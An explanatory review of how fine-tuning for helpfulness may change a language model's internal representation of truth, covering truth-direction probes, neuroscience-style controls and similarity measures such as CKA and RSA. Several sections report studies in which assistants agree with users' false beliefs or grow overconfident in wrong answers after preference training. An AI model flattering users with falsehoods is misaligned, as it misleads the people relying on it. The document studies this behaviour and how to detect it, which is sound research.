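# Measuring how fine-tuning for helpfulness changes a language model's internal representation of honesty

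## What is a representation of honesty, and why might training for helpfulness change it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Companies make assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training a network on a very large body of text, then training it further to answer questions, follow instructions and hold a conversation. This further training changes what the model writes, and it may also change how the model internally represents truth, falsehood and lying. Researchers study this by comparing the numbers inside a model before and after the further training. The comparison is difficult because the two versions also differ in many ways unrelated to honesty, and a measure can pick up those differences as easily as the relevant ones.

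### From base model to assistant

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer adds something to the list, based on its current numbers and on information from earlier tokens. An activation is the list at one layer for one position in the text. In a large Llama model from Meta, it has 8,192 entries, so one can picture it as a point in 8,192-dimensional space. A thousand sentences give a thousand points, and the arrangement of these points (their distances, directions and spread) is the representational geometry. After the last layer, the model turns its final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

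A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. It continues whatever it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes a complete post-training recipe that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and its stages are typical. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues; Tülu 3 uses about 939,000 prompts for this stage. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another AI model has marked one answer as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers to tasks such as mathematics problems and receives a reward only when a check finds the answer correct.

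Preference training has two common forms. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a version that begins with a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Once these predictions fit the raters' choices, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. The second form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

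### How researchers find a truth direction

The usual way to look for a representation of truth goes back to Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote simple statements that were clearly true or clearly false, such as sentences that place a city in a country, ran them through Llama 2 models and recorded the activation over the closing punctuation mark. Then they took the average of the activations for the true statements, μ₊, and for the false ones, μ₋, and subtracted:

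t = μ₊ − μ₋

The result t is a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. It also gives a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. If h is a new activation minus the centre of the data, the probe gives the probability of "true" as p = σ(t · h), where t · h is the sum of the products of matching entries. In two dimensions, if the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), then t = (2, 0) and the centre is (2, 1). A new statement at (2.8, 0.5) has h = (0.8, −0.5), so t · h = 1.6 and p is about 0.83.

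Logistic regression uses the same formula for p but fits the weights to best separate the labelled examples. It can give a different direction from the difference in means when another feature, such as the topic of the sentence, overlaps with truth in activation space, because logistic regression adjusts its direction to avoid the interference and the difference in means does not.

This research also makes repeated use of cosine similarity and AUROC. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions a and b, (a · b)/(‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ is the length of a. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples. It is the chance that a random positive example, here a true statement, scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below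 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the examples in reverse. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged because it depends only on their order.

Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction t to the activations h while the model runs, h′ = h + λt, and observes the output. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) set λ to 1 or −1 to flip a model's verdict between TRUE and FALSE. Marks and Tegmark scored such flips so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. They fitted directions to statements about cities and their negations, then steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on statements about Spanish words. The two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference-in-means direction scored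 0.85 and the logistic one 0.33, so a probe's accuracy apparently does not show how strongly its direction affects the model's output.

Negated sentences help to test whether such a probe only separates likely text from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, truth and probability correlate at −0.63. Marks and Tegmark found that probes fitted to likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on data of this kind, so the models represent something beyond plausibility. However, simple statements cannot show whether that something is truth or what is commonly believed.

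A base model can have a truth direction even though nobody has trained it to be truthful. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) offers one explanation. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading predicts the rest better. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a line. Post-training therefore starts from a model that already has some encoding of truth, which it may change.

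### Four things that papers call honesty

"Honesty" refers to several properties in this literature. The false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can illustrate four of them.

- The truth of a statement the model reads: a researcher feeds in "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and checks whether the activations mark it as false.
- The truth of the model's own answer: a user asks for the capital, and the model replies "Sydney" because it has the fact wrong.
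- Lying on instruction: a prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, and it says "Sydney" although it otherwise answers "Canberra".
- Sycophantic lying: a user remarks "I believe it's Sydney", and a model that would otherwise answer "Canberra" agrees.

A measure of one property may not measure another. A model that is mistaken about Australia gives a false answer without being dishonest, and a probe for what the model represents as true should show nothing unusual. When a model is told to answer falsely, the false answer is also obedient, so a probe may be detecting obedience. When a model is sycophantic, its false answer also agrees with the user. Marks and Tegmark explicitly defined "truth" as the factuality of statements and excluded question answering, deception and compliance, though later work has often used their method for all of these.

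Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested the difference on a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions from a standard exam set, asked again with a made-up biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. Probes fitted to ordinary true and false statements reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies, little better than guessing. A probe fitted to all the kinds of data together did well on every kind. So the model does represent its sycophantic answers differently from honest ones, but the factual probes missed the difference. Some of these answers may not be lies, however, because an expert's opinion is evidence, and the model may have revised its estimate when told that the user had, for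 example, a doctorate in mathematics.

### Why training for helpfulness might matter

The formulas for RLHF and DPO have no term for truth, so truth affects training only through the choices of raters, who are fallible. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people, and the reward models that learn from them, often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are over-represented among the base model's high-reward answers, because training makes high-reward answers more common.

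Confidence can also grow because of the shape of the DPO loss. Let Δ be how much more DPO has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where β is a positive constant. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox* that its slope, −βσ(−βΔ), is negative for every finite Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even on a question the model knows nothing about. When they ran DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the number of wrong answers it gave with a probability of at least 0.95 rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight. Eight passes is a stress test, and the second pass added only 115.

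Early behavioural evidence suggested that this training made models less accurate. Li and colleagues trained four base models of between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 preference pairs that Anthropic had released for general helpfulness and harmlessness. They then tested the models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by 25% on average. Most of the drop came from SFT, and RLHF or DPO added less. The smallest base model failed to repeat any of the offered options on about 8% of the questions, but those failures lowered its score before training, so they cannot explain the fall. The models were small even for 2024, and the result is best treated as a historical finding.

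Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a newer and better-controlled experiment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote the assistant's replies in real conversations to sound warmer, trying to keep the content the same, and used SFT to train five existing assistants, including GPT-4o, on the result. The warm versions had error rates 7.43 percentage points higher on average across four factual tests, and 8.4 points higher on TruthfulQA. When the user's message stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself is unlikely to have caused the harm. General knowledge and arithmetic scores held up in all but the smallest model. Because all five models were already assistants,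 the experiment isolates the effect of warmth, one part of helpfulness, and doesn't cover all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Other recipes have the opposite effect. In Lambert and colleagues' Tülu 3 models, TruthfulQA scores rose from 46.8 after SFT to 56.1 after DPO in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 55.7 to 67.9 in the 70-billion-parameter model. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports a similar trend for the open model OLMo 3. DPO increased both the number of claims supported by sources and the number of refusals, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then raised the share of supported claims. The conflict with the 2024 result is less direct than it seems, because Li and colleagues saw most of the loss during SFT, and these comparisons start after SFT. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, sycophancy was also largely in place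 by the end of SFT. Whether post-training helps or harms accuracy seems to depend on the data and the stage.

These figures all measure whether the model's own answers are true. A lower score could mean that the model no longer represents the fact, or that it still does but says something else. Only the second case concerns honesty, and researchers look at activations because they cannot distinguish the two cases from behaviour alone.

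### Relevant changes and nuisance changes

A relevant change alters how the model encodes or reads out truth or honesty in a way that affects whether it says what it represents as true. Readout is how later computation turns represented information into an answer. A nuisance change is a difference in a measurement that appears even though the model encodes and uses truth as it did before.

The distance between a model's average activations for true and false statements is an unreliable measure of how training changes its honesty. Suppose training makes every activation 50% longer. The distance also grows by 50%, but most current models would still give the same answers, because they rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. Now suppose training changes only a layer after the measured one, and the model starts to agree with users who think Sydney is the capital of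 Australia. The model has become less honest, but the distance stays the same. Cosine similarity between the truth directions before and after training is unaffected by the rescaling, but it also misses the second change.

Researchers may fit a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the post-trained one (a frozen probe), or fit a new one on each (a refitted probe). Both methods can mislead. A frozen probe can lose accuracy because the truth direction has rotated, or only because all the activations have shifted past the probe's threshold. A refitted probe is fitted to the new direction, so its accuracy can stay high even when the direction has rotated. Behavioural measures can also be hard to interpret. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) observes that the rate at which a model changes its answer under pressure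 mixes how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly it held its answer.

Prompt format is perhaps the easiest confounder to overlook. A post-trained model usually receives its input through a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns with special tokens, whereas a base model usually gets plain text. Huang and colleagues separated the effect of prompt format from that of post-training by counting confident errors on 22,267 factual questions under three conditions.

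| Model | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template | Share of the rise that remains in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Their counts support this only for Mistral-7B, and only narrowly. In the other two models, most of the rise disappears when the template is removed, but the plain-text errors are still four to six times as frequent as in the base model, so the weights do matter. It is also unclear whether the remaining rise reflects a change in honesty. Probes on the intermediate layers found no sign that the models still encoded the right answer, which suggests that they had become more confident in their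 mistakes and were not concealing anything.

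## How do neuroscientists compare a brain before and after learning?

Neuroscientists who study learning also have to separate its effects from changes that would have happened anyway. An animal's brain activity differs between the first and last days of training partly because the animal has become used to the stimuli and because brain activity varies from day to day. In the standard experiment, researchers present the same stimuli before and after training and record many neurons at once. Each response is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, like an activation in a language model. The researchers then check whether the same change occurs for stimuli not used in training or in untrained animals.

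Testing untrained stimuli alongside trained ones helps neuroscientists distinguish learning from a general change in brain activity. In *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* (2026), zebrafish learned to tell certain odours apart, and their brain responses to those odours became easier to separate from other responses. A general change in activity would probably have affected all the odours alike, so the selective effect suggests learning. Fish whose responses were easier to separate also discriminated the odours better.

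### A test for a shared code

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two macaques, starting on the first day the monkeys encountered a new rule. Each trial showed a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square or green followed by a diamond led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not. Once the monkeys had learned the rule, the researchers added two new colours, pink and khaki, one equivalent to blue and the other to green. They use "context" to mean which shape is rewarded after a given colour.

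They measured how much each neuron's firing differed between the two contexts, once with the old colours and once with the new ones. At first, the two differences were not significantly correlated across neurons (correlation −0.15). In the last stage of learning, the correlation was 0.37, so a neuron that favoured one of the old colours now tended to favour its new equivalent.

Cross-set decoding tests the same thing for the whole population. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to tell the two contexts apart from the responses to the old colours, then applied it unchanged to the responses to the new colours, and vice versa. This works only if roughly the same direction separates the contexts in both sets. Ying and colleagues likewise tested factual probes on sycophantic lies without refitting them. Cross-set decoding improved with learning, while ordinary decoding, with fitting and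 testing on the same set, did not improve. The neurons carried information about context all along, but learning changed how that information was arranged, which a probe refitted to each set would not have shown.

The researchers used activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming, so expectation of reward cannot explain the shared code. However, the study had no monkeys that saw the new colours without learning what they meant. Early on, the neurons distinguished strongly between old and new colours, which Wójcik and colleagues interpret as an effect of novelty. Some of the improvement in cross-set decoding may therefore have occurred because the new colours became familiar.

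### Enhancement, shrinkage, rotation and warping

A brain can become better at telling two stimuli apart in several ways. Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues (2025), in *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models of visual perceptual learning*, separated them with a measure called linear Fisher information, which is high when two sets of responses lie far apart relative to their spread. Leaving out constants, it is

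I = (‖d‖² / v) · Σᵢ (uᵢ² / wᵢ)

Here d is the difference between the mean responses to the two stimuli and v is the average variance of the responses around their means. The responses vary more along some axes than others, so wᵢ is the variance along axis i relative to the average, and uᵢ shows how closely the direction of d matches that axis. Training can raise I through four changes:

- Signal enhancement: the two means move apart, so ‖d‖ grows.
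- Shrinkage: the responses vary less from trial to trial, so v falls.
- Signal rotation: d turns towards axes with little variance.
- Warping: the variance moves from some axes to others while its average stays the same.

Suppose d = (2, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Then I = 4/4 = 1. If shrinkage halves both variances, I rises to 2. If d instead rotates to (0, 2), I rises to 4, because the difference now lies along the axis with less variance. If warping then swaps the two variances, I falls back to 1.

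Cheng and colleagues found a pattern like this in real data. They trained the first layers of AlexNet, a pretrained image-recognition network, to detect a tilt of one degree, with ten random seeds for each of four orientations. They then replaced the values from before this training with those from after it, one kind of change at a time, and recorded how much each step added to I. Shrinkage accounted for most of the increase. The distance between the means did not grow in any layer. The difference between the means rotated by about 50° to 70°, but warping largely cancelled the benefit of that rotation.

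The same analysis gave similar results for 22 people who practised judging the direction of motion for ten days, and for two monkeys that learned to compare contrasts. The monkey data are less clear because they weakly suggest that the distance between the means increased. Because the terms in the formula multiply, the share of the gain credited to each change also depends on the order of the steps. The study examined only trained stimuli, so it cannot show whether the shrinkage was specific to them.

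Both simple measures from the previous section would have been misleading here. The distance between the means stayed about the same even though discrimination improved. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after training would have been only about 0.3 to 0.6. That looks like a large change, but the rotation made little difference once the change in noise was taken into account.

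### Untrained animals and mere exposure

In *Geometric reshaping of task-relevant representations in the primary visual cortex supports perceptual decisions*, Corbo, Caglar and colleagues (2026) compared mice that had learned to respond to one orientation of a pattern and ignore another with naive mice that only watched the same patterns. In the trained mice, the neural responses to each pattern were more compact and varied along fewer dimensions from the start of the trial, and the two sets of responses moved further apart as the trial went on. The position of a single neural response along the line between the two sets also predicted how likely the mouse was to respond, which makes it more likely that the geometry matters for the decision. However, only the trained mice were performing a task, so attention or expectation of reward could explain part of the difference. Comparing a post-trained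 model in its chat template with a base model on plain text has the same weakness.

A fall in dimensionality is hard to interpret by itself. *The geometry of primary visual cortex representations is dynamically adapted to task performance* (Caglar, Corbo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same laboratory, compared ten trained mice with seven naive mice. Dimensionality was lower in the trained mice, but at a given level of difficulty it did not explain which of them performed better. Manifold capacity, a measure of how easily a linear classifier can separate the sets of responses, correlated with performance.

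Theory also suggests that a fall in dimensionality could be an improvement or a loss, depending on the stage of learning. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) derived the error of a difference-in-means classifier, the kind that Marks and Tegmark used to find truth directions. Dimensionality affects this error when the classifier has few training examples, but the effect fades as examples accumulate. The best code has fewer dimensions early in learning than late.

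Naive animals that have never seen the stimuli also differ from trained animals in familiarity, which changes brain activity on its own. *Sequential experience reshapes population representations in visual cortex* (2026) reports that monkeys' brains responded more weakly to a picture the second time the monkeys saw it, although their task did not involve the picture.

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, measured how much of an apparent learning effect comes from exposure to the stimuli alone. They recorded up to about 90,000 neurons at a time in mice running through virtual corridors with different textures on the walls. One group received water in one of the corridors and learned to lick in anticipation. A second group ran through the same corridors without rewards, and a third saw only simple gratings. After training, many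 more neurons in the medial visual areas distinguished between the textures in both the rewarded and unrewarded groups, but not in the mice that saw gratings. The clearest difference between the first two groups was a signal in the anterior areas that predicted reward, which appeared only in the rewarded mice.

The groups were small, with four rewarded and nine unrewarded mice in the main comparison, but the result is a strong reason for any study to include an exposure control. Without the unrewarded mice, the researchers would probably have concluded that the task caused changes that came from seeing the textures. The exposure effects were still useful, since mice with earlier unrewarded exposure learned a later task faster.

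### Codes that change while behaviour stays the same

Neural codes can also change when an animal is learning nothing new, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run through a virtual maze. Of the neurons that fired at a particular place in the maze, 60% changed their preferred place within two weeks and 80% within a month, while the mice's behaviour stayed about the same.

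One explanation for stable behaviour is that neural activity changes in dimensions that don't affect the readout. Suppose later brain areas add the activity of two neurons. If the activity changes from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the sum is still 4 and behaviour stays the same, but a probe that relied on the first neuron would now fail.

Rule and colleagues found that this explanation is mostly right but incomplete. A linear decoder fitted on one day became less accurate over the following days, so some of the drift affected directions that carried information about the mouse's position and movement. A single decoder fitted to several days together was only slightly less accurate than decoders fitted to each day, and much more accurate than it would have been if the drift had been purely random. Letting the decoder's weights change by roughly 12% to 25% per session recovered most of the remaining loss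 in accuracy. If a probe fitted on a base language model fails after post-training, a researcher can likewise fit one probe to both models together and check whether one direction works in both.

Drift can also look like learning. Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, simulated a small network of 12 neurons with a fixed readout. The network first learned the correct outputs for eight inputs. The simulation then changed its connections at random, but allowed only changes that kept all eight outputs the same. Three things happened that researchers often credit to learning:

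- Fewer neurons had intermediate levels of activity, so the representation became sparser.
- Responses that were similar at first became less correlated.
- The representation changed quickly at first and then more slowly.

The sparsity arises because any input below a neuron's threshold leaves it silent, whereas only one input produces a given intermediate level of activity. Random changes therefore tend to silence neurons. They also tend to push neurons to their maximum activity, which many different inputs can likewise produce. The simulation shows that drift can cause these effects, but it doesn't show how much of the change in a real brain comes from drift. After drifting, the network was less affected by random disturbances to its connections but learned new tasks less easily. A change that leaves every current answer the same could therefore still affect later training.

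Behaviour can also change a lot with little change in the representation. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify images by one feature in one context and by another feature in a second context. Networks that started with large random weights learned the task mainly by adjusting their readout. Those that started with small weights learned it by reorganising their internal representation, which kept the relevant feature in each context and suppressed the other. In people who had learned a similar task, brain scans of frontal and parietal areas looked more like the second kind of network.

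### When sampling noise looks like movement

Brain recordings are noisy, so the average response to a stimulus will seem to change between two sessions even if it hasn't. Kakaei and Braun (2024), in *Gradual change of cortical representations with growing visual expertise for synthetic shapes*, tested how large this effect is. Eight people viewed computer-generated objects in a brain scanner over three sessions. Fifteen objects appeared about 216 times each, mixed with 360 others that appeared once. Participants said whether each object was familiar, and their accuracy rose from 50% to about 90%.

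The researchers divided the recordings into 18 runs and measured how far the average response to each object moved from one run to the next. They then shuffled each object's trials across the whole experiment and divided them into 18 artificial runs. Shuffling removes any real change over time, so any remaining movement must come from noise. The real responses moved slightly less than the shuffled ones, so the measured movement, though well above zero, was no evidence that the representations of individual objects had shifted.

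The distance between successive runs was also about 1.4 times the distance from a run to the overall average. Noise would produce this ratio, because the difference between two independent noisy averages is about √2, or 1.4, times as large as the error in each. Small real shifts may still have occurred, since each object appeared only about 12 times per run. Another measure did detect a change in the same data, with responses to familiar objects becoming easier to distinguish from responses to objects that appeared once.

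### The same controls for language models

Each of these controls has a counterpart for language models.

| Other explanation for a change | Control in neuroscience | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training changed all representations | Stimuli that the training left out | An untrained concept |
| The code varies without any relevant learning | Repeated recordings while behaviour is stable | A second fine-tuning run with another seed |
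| Exposure alone caused the change | Animals that see the stimuli without rewards | Fine-tuning on neutral data |
| The sample was too small | Shuffled trials | Repeating the measurement on random subsets of the prompts |

An untrained concept is one that the training should not affect, such as the difference between singular and plural nouns. If the truth direction and the singular–plural direction both rotate by 30°, the rotation is probably a general effect of training. Post-training dialogues cover so many subjects that it is hard to be sure a concept is untrained, so using several such concepts as controls is safer than using one.

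The size of a rotation alone doesn't show whether training reliably causes it, so a second run starts from the same base model and uses the same data in a different random order. Suppose the truth direction rotates by 30° in each run. If the two new directions are only 5° apart, training reliably causes that rotation. If they are about 41° apart, the two runs have moved in unrelated directions, because that is the angle produced by two 30° rotations at right angles to each other.

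Fine-tuning a model on neutral data shows which changes any similar training would cause. The neutral dialogues should match the real ones in number, length and chat template, but should not train the model to be more agreeable or more confident. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold-style training is this kind of control for changes in behaviour. If the neutral run rotates the truth direction almost as much as the helpfulness run, then learning to be helpful is not the main cause of the rotation. The rotation could still affect honesty, just as exposure to the textures helped Zhong and colleagues' mice. To test that, researchers need to link the rotation to behaviour, for example by checking whether an activation's position along the truth direction predicts which questions the model will answer falsely.

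### Where the analogy fails

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, but a language model with fixed weights gives the same activations for the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. So training has no trial-to-trial variance to reduce. To use Cheng and colleagues' formula, a researcher would have to measure the spread across different statements instead. Much of that spread comes from the statements' topics and wording, so if it shrinks, the model may have lost information about what the statements mean. The estimated truth direction would also still have sampling error, because another set of statements would give a somewhat different direction.

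The second difference is that fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each entry in an activation starts with the same role it had in the base model. Researchers can therefore directly compare directions from the two models, or apply a probe trained on one to the other without retraining it. Neuroscientists often cannot do this. Wójcik and colleagues moved their electrodes before every session and recorded different neurons each time, so they compared the old and new colours within each stage of learning. The code can still change even when researchers can track the same units. Rule and colleagues followed the same neurons for weeks, and decoders trained on a single day's recordings still became less accurate.

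Language models also allow better-controlled experiments than animals do. Researchers can train identical copies of the base model on the real data, on the same data with a different random seed, and on neutral data. A mouse can learn a task for the first time only once, so neuroscientists have to use other mice as controls, and their brains were already different before the experiment began.

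## What do the similarity measures compute, and what can they not see?

To compare a base model with its post-trained copy, researchers usually run the same statements through both and record the activations at the same layer. This gives two tables, X for the base model and Y for the post-trained one, with one row per statement and one column per entry in the activation vector. A similarity measure reduces the two tables to one number. Five measures are common in neuroscience and machine learning, and they differ mainly in which changes they ignore. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call a measure invariant to a transformation, such as a rotation, if applying that transformation to either table never changes the score.

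The formulas assume the researcher has centred each table by subtracting each column's average from its entries. ‖X‖ is the overall size of the table X, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Comparing pairs of statements

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers often compare two brains, or a brain and a model, and no neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other. RSA avoids this problem by comparing distances within each system. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, describe three steps, the last of which tests how well competing models predict brain data. Comparing two language models takes only the first two:

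1. Measure the distance between every pair of statements in each model, for example the Euclidean distance D(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖. A thousand statements give 499,500 pairs.
2. Correlate the two lists of distances: RSA = corr(D_X, D_Y).

If the distances between three statements are 1, 2 and 3 in the base model and 2, 4 and 6 in the post-trained one, the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, because every distance has doubled.

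The choice of distance affects what RSA ignores. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that RSA ignores rotation if the distance does, and gives Euclidean distance as an example.

Rotating the activations changes the score when RSA uses correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two activations. This distance subtracts from each activation the average of its entries, and rotation changes that average. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes RSA with cosine distance as sensitive to rotation too, but this is a mistake, because rotation preserves angles. Two papers that both report "RSA" may therefore have used measures that detect different changes to the activations.

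Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products where RSA uses distances. The researcher calculates the dot product of every pair of activations within each model, multiplies the matching values from the two models and adds up the results. Dividing by the size of each set of dot products puts the score between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that this is the same as

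CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Apart from a constant factor, YᵀX holds the covariance of every activation entry in one model with every activation entry in the other, and XᵀX and YᵀY hold the covariances within each model. The standard estimate is too high when activations have many more entries than there are statements, unless the researcher corrects it.

### Matching one space to another

Procrustes distance measures what remains of the difference between two tables after the best possible rotation or reflection, Q:

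P = min ‖XQ − Y‖ over all Q

We can compute P without searching for Q, because P² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. P is 0 if post-training only rotates the activations, and half of ‖X‖ if it only makes them all 50% longer. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) describes a closely related measure that also ignores uniform scaling, the angle θ for which cos θ = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖).

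Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows much more freedom in matching the two spaces. It looks for a weighted sum of the base model's entries, Xa, and a weighted sum of the post-trained model's entries, Yb, that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb) over all a and b

CCA then finds a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has one correlation for each dimension. The usual score is the average of these correlations. Since the weights can undo any stretching or mixing of the entries, the score doesn't change under any invertible linear map (a linear change that another linear change can reverse).

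This freedom makes CCA useless for small sets of statements. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. With 1,000 statements and 8,192 entries for each, CCA would normally give a perfect score even if one table held random numbers. A variant called SVCCA first discards the axes with the least variance, usually keeping enough axes to explain 99% of the variance.

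### Distances without upward bias

Sampling error makes two averages look further apart than they are. Suppose a model doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones, and a researcher averages its activations for 100 of each. If each activation has 8,192 entries with a variance of 1, the squared distance between the averages would still be about 2 × 8,192/100, or 164. *Representational models* explains that the errors cannot cancel because the calculation squares them before adding them.

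The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance removes this bias by using two separate sets of statements, A and B. Let δ_A be the difference between the average true and false activations in set A, and δ_B the same difference in set B. Then

d² = δ_Aᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ_B

The errors in A are unrelated to those in B, so their product averages to zero. When there is no real difference, the estimate is negative about as often as it is positive. Σ is the covariance of the activations around their class averages, and its inverse gives less weight to axes along which the activations vary a lot. Without the split into two sets, d² would be the linear Fisher information that Cheng and colleagues used, apart from constants.

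For activations with 8,192 entries, Σ has more than 33 million distinct values, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand statements. Schütt and colleagues recommend a shrinkage estimate, which pulls Σ towards a simpler matrix, such as one that contains only the variances.

The two differences being compared can also come from before and after a change. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three people before they lost an arm and for between six months and five years afterwards. They multiplied the difference between two fingers' activity patterns before the amputation by the same difference afterwards, when the participants moved their phantom fingers. The result is large only if the difference still points in roughly the same direction, and it stayed well above zero in all three people. They also fitted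 a classifier before the amputation and tested it at the last scan, which is equivalent to using a frozen probe. It identified the finger in 90%, 67% and 89% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The participant with the lowest score already had trouble moving the hand before the operation.

### Which changes each measure ignores

| Measure | Does rotation change it? | Does uniform scaling? | Do other invertible linear maps? |
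|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | No | No | Yes |
| RSA, correlation distance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear CKA | No | No | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes angle | No | No | Yes |
| CCA | No | No | No |
| Cross-validated Mahalanobis distance within each model | No | No | No |
| Cross-validated Mahalanobis distance between models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row for the distance within each model assumes a full estimate of Σ, computed separately for each model. With shrinkage, the invariance to other linear maps is only approximate. The last row assumes that Σ comes from the base model.

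### Why CKA can miss the loss of truth

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA compares every axis of one model with every axis of the other and weights each comparison by the variance along both. Suppose the two models have the same uncorrelated axes, with variances a₁, a₂ and so on in the base model and b₁, b₂ and so on in the post-trained one. CKA is then the normalised dot product of the two lists of variances:

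CKA = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Imagine a base model with two axes, one for writing style with a variance of 100 and one for truth with a variance of 1. Post-training deletes the truth axis, so the variances change from (100, 1) to (100, 0):

CKA = (100 × 100 + 1 × 0) / (√10,001 × 100) ≈ 0.99995

The post-trained model no longer distinguishes true from false statements at this layer, yet CKA has barely changed. Truth would need to account for about a third as much variance as style for its deletion to lower CKA to 0.95.

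Now imagine a model with two style axes and a truth axis, with variances of 100, 50 and 1. Post-training cuts the first style axis to 10 and leaves truth alone:

CKA = (100 × 10 + 50 × 50 + 1 × 1) / (√12,501 × √2,601) ≈ 0.61

A researcher relying on CKA would conclude that the second model had changed far more, although only the first had lost anything relevant to honesty. RSA with squared Euclidean distances gives almost the same two numbers as CKA if the values on the style axes follow a bell curve. The Procrustes angle is less extreme because it depends on standard deviations, but it ranks the changes the same way, at about 6° for the deletion and 31° for the change in style.

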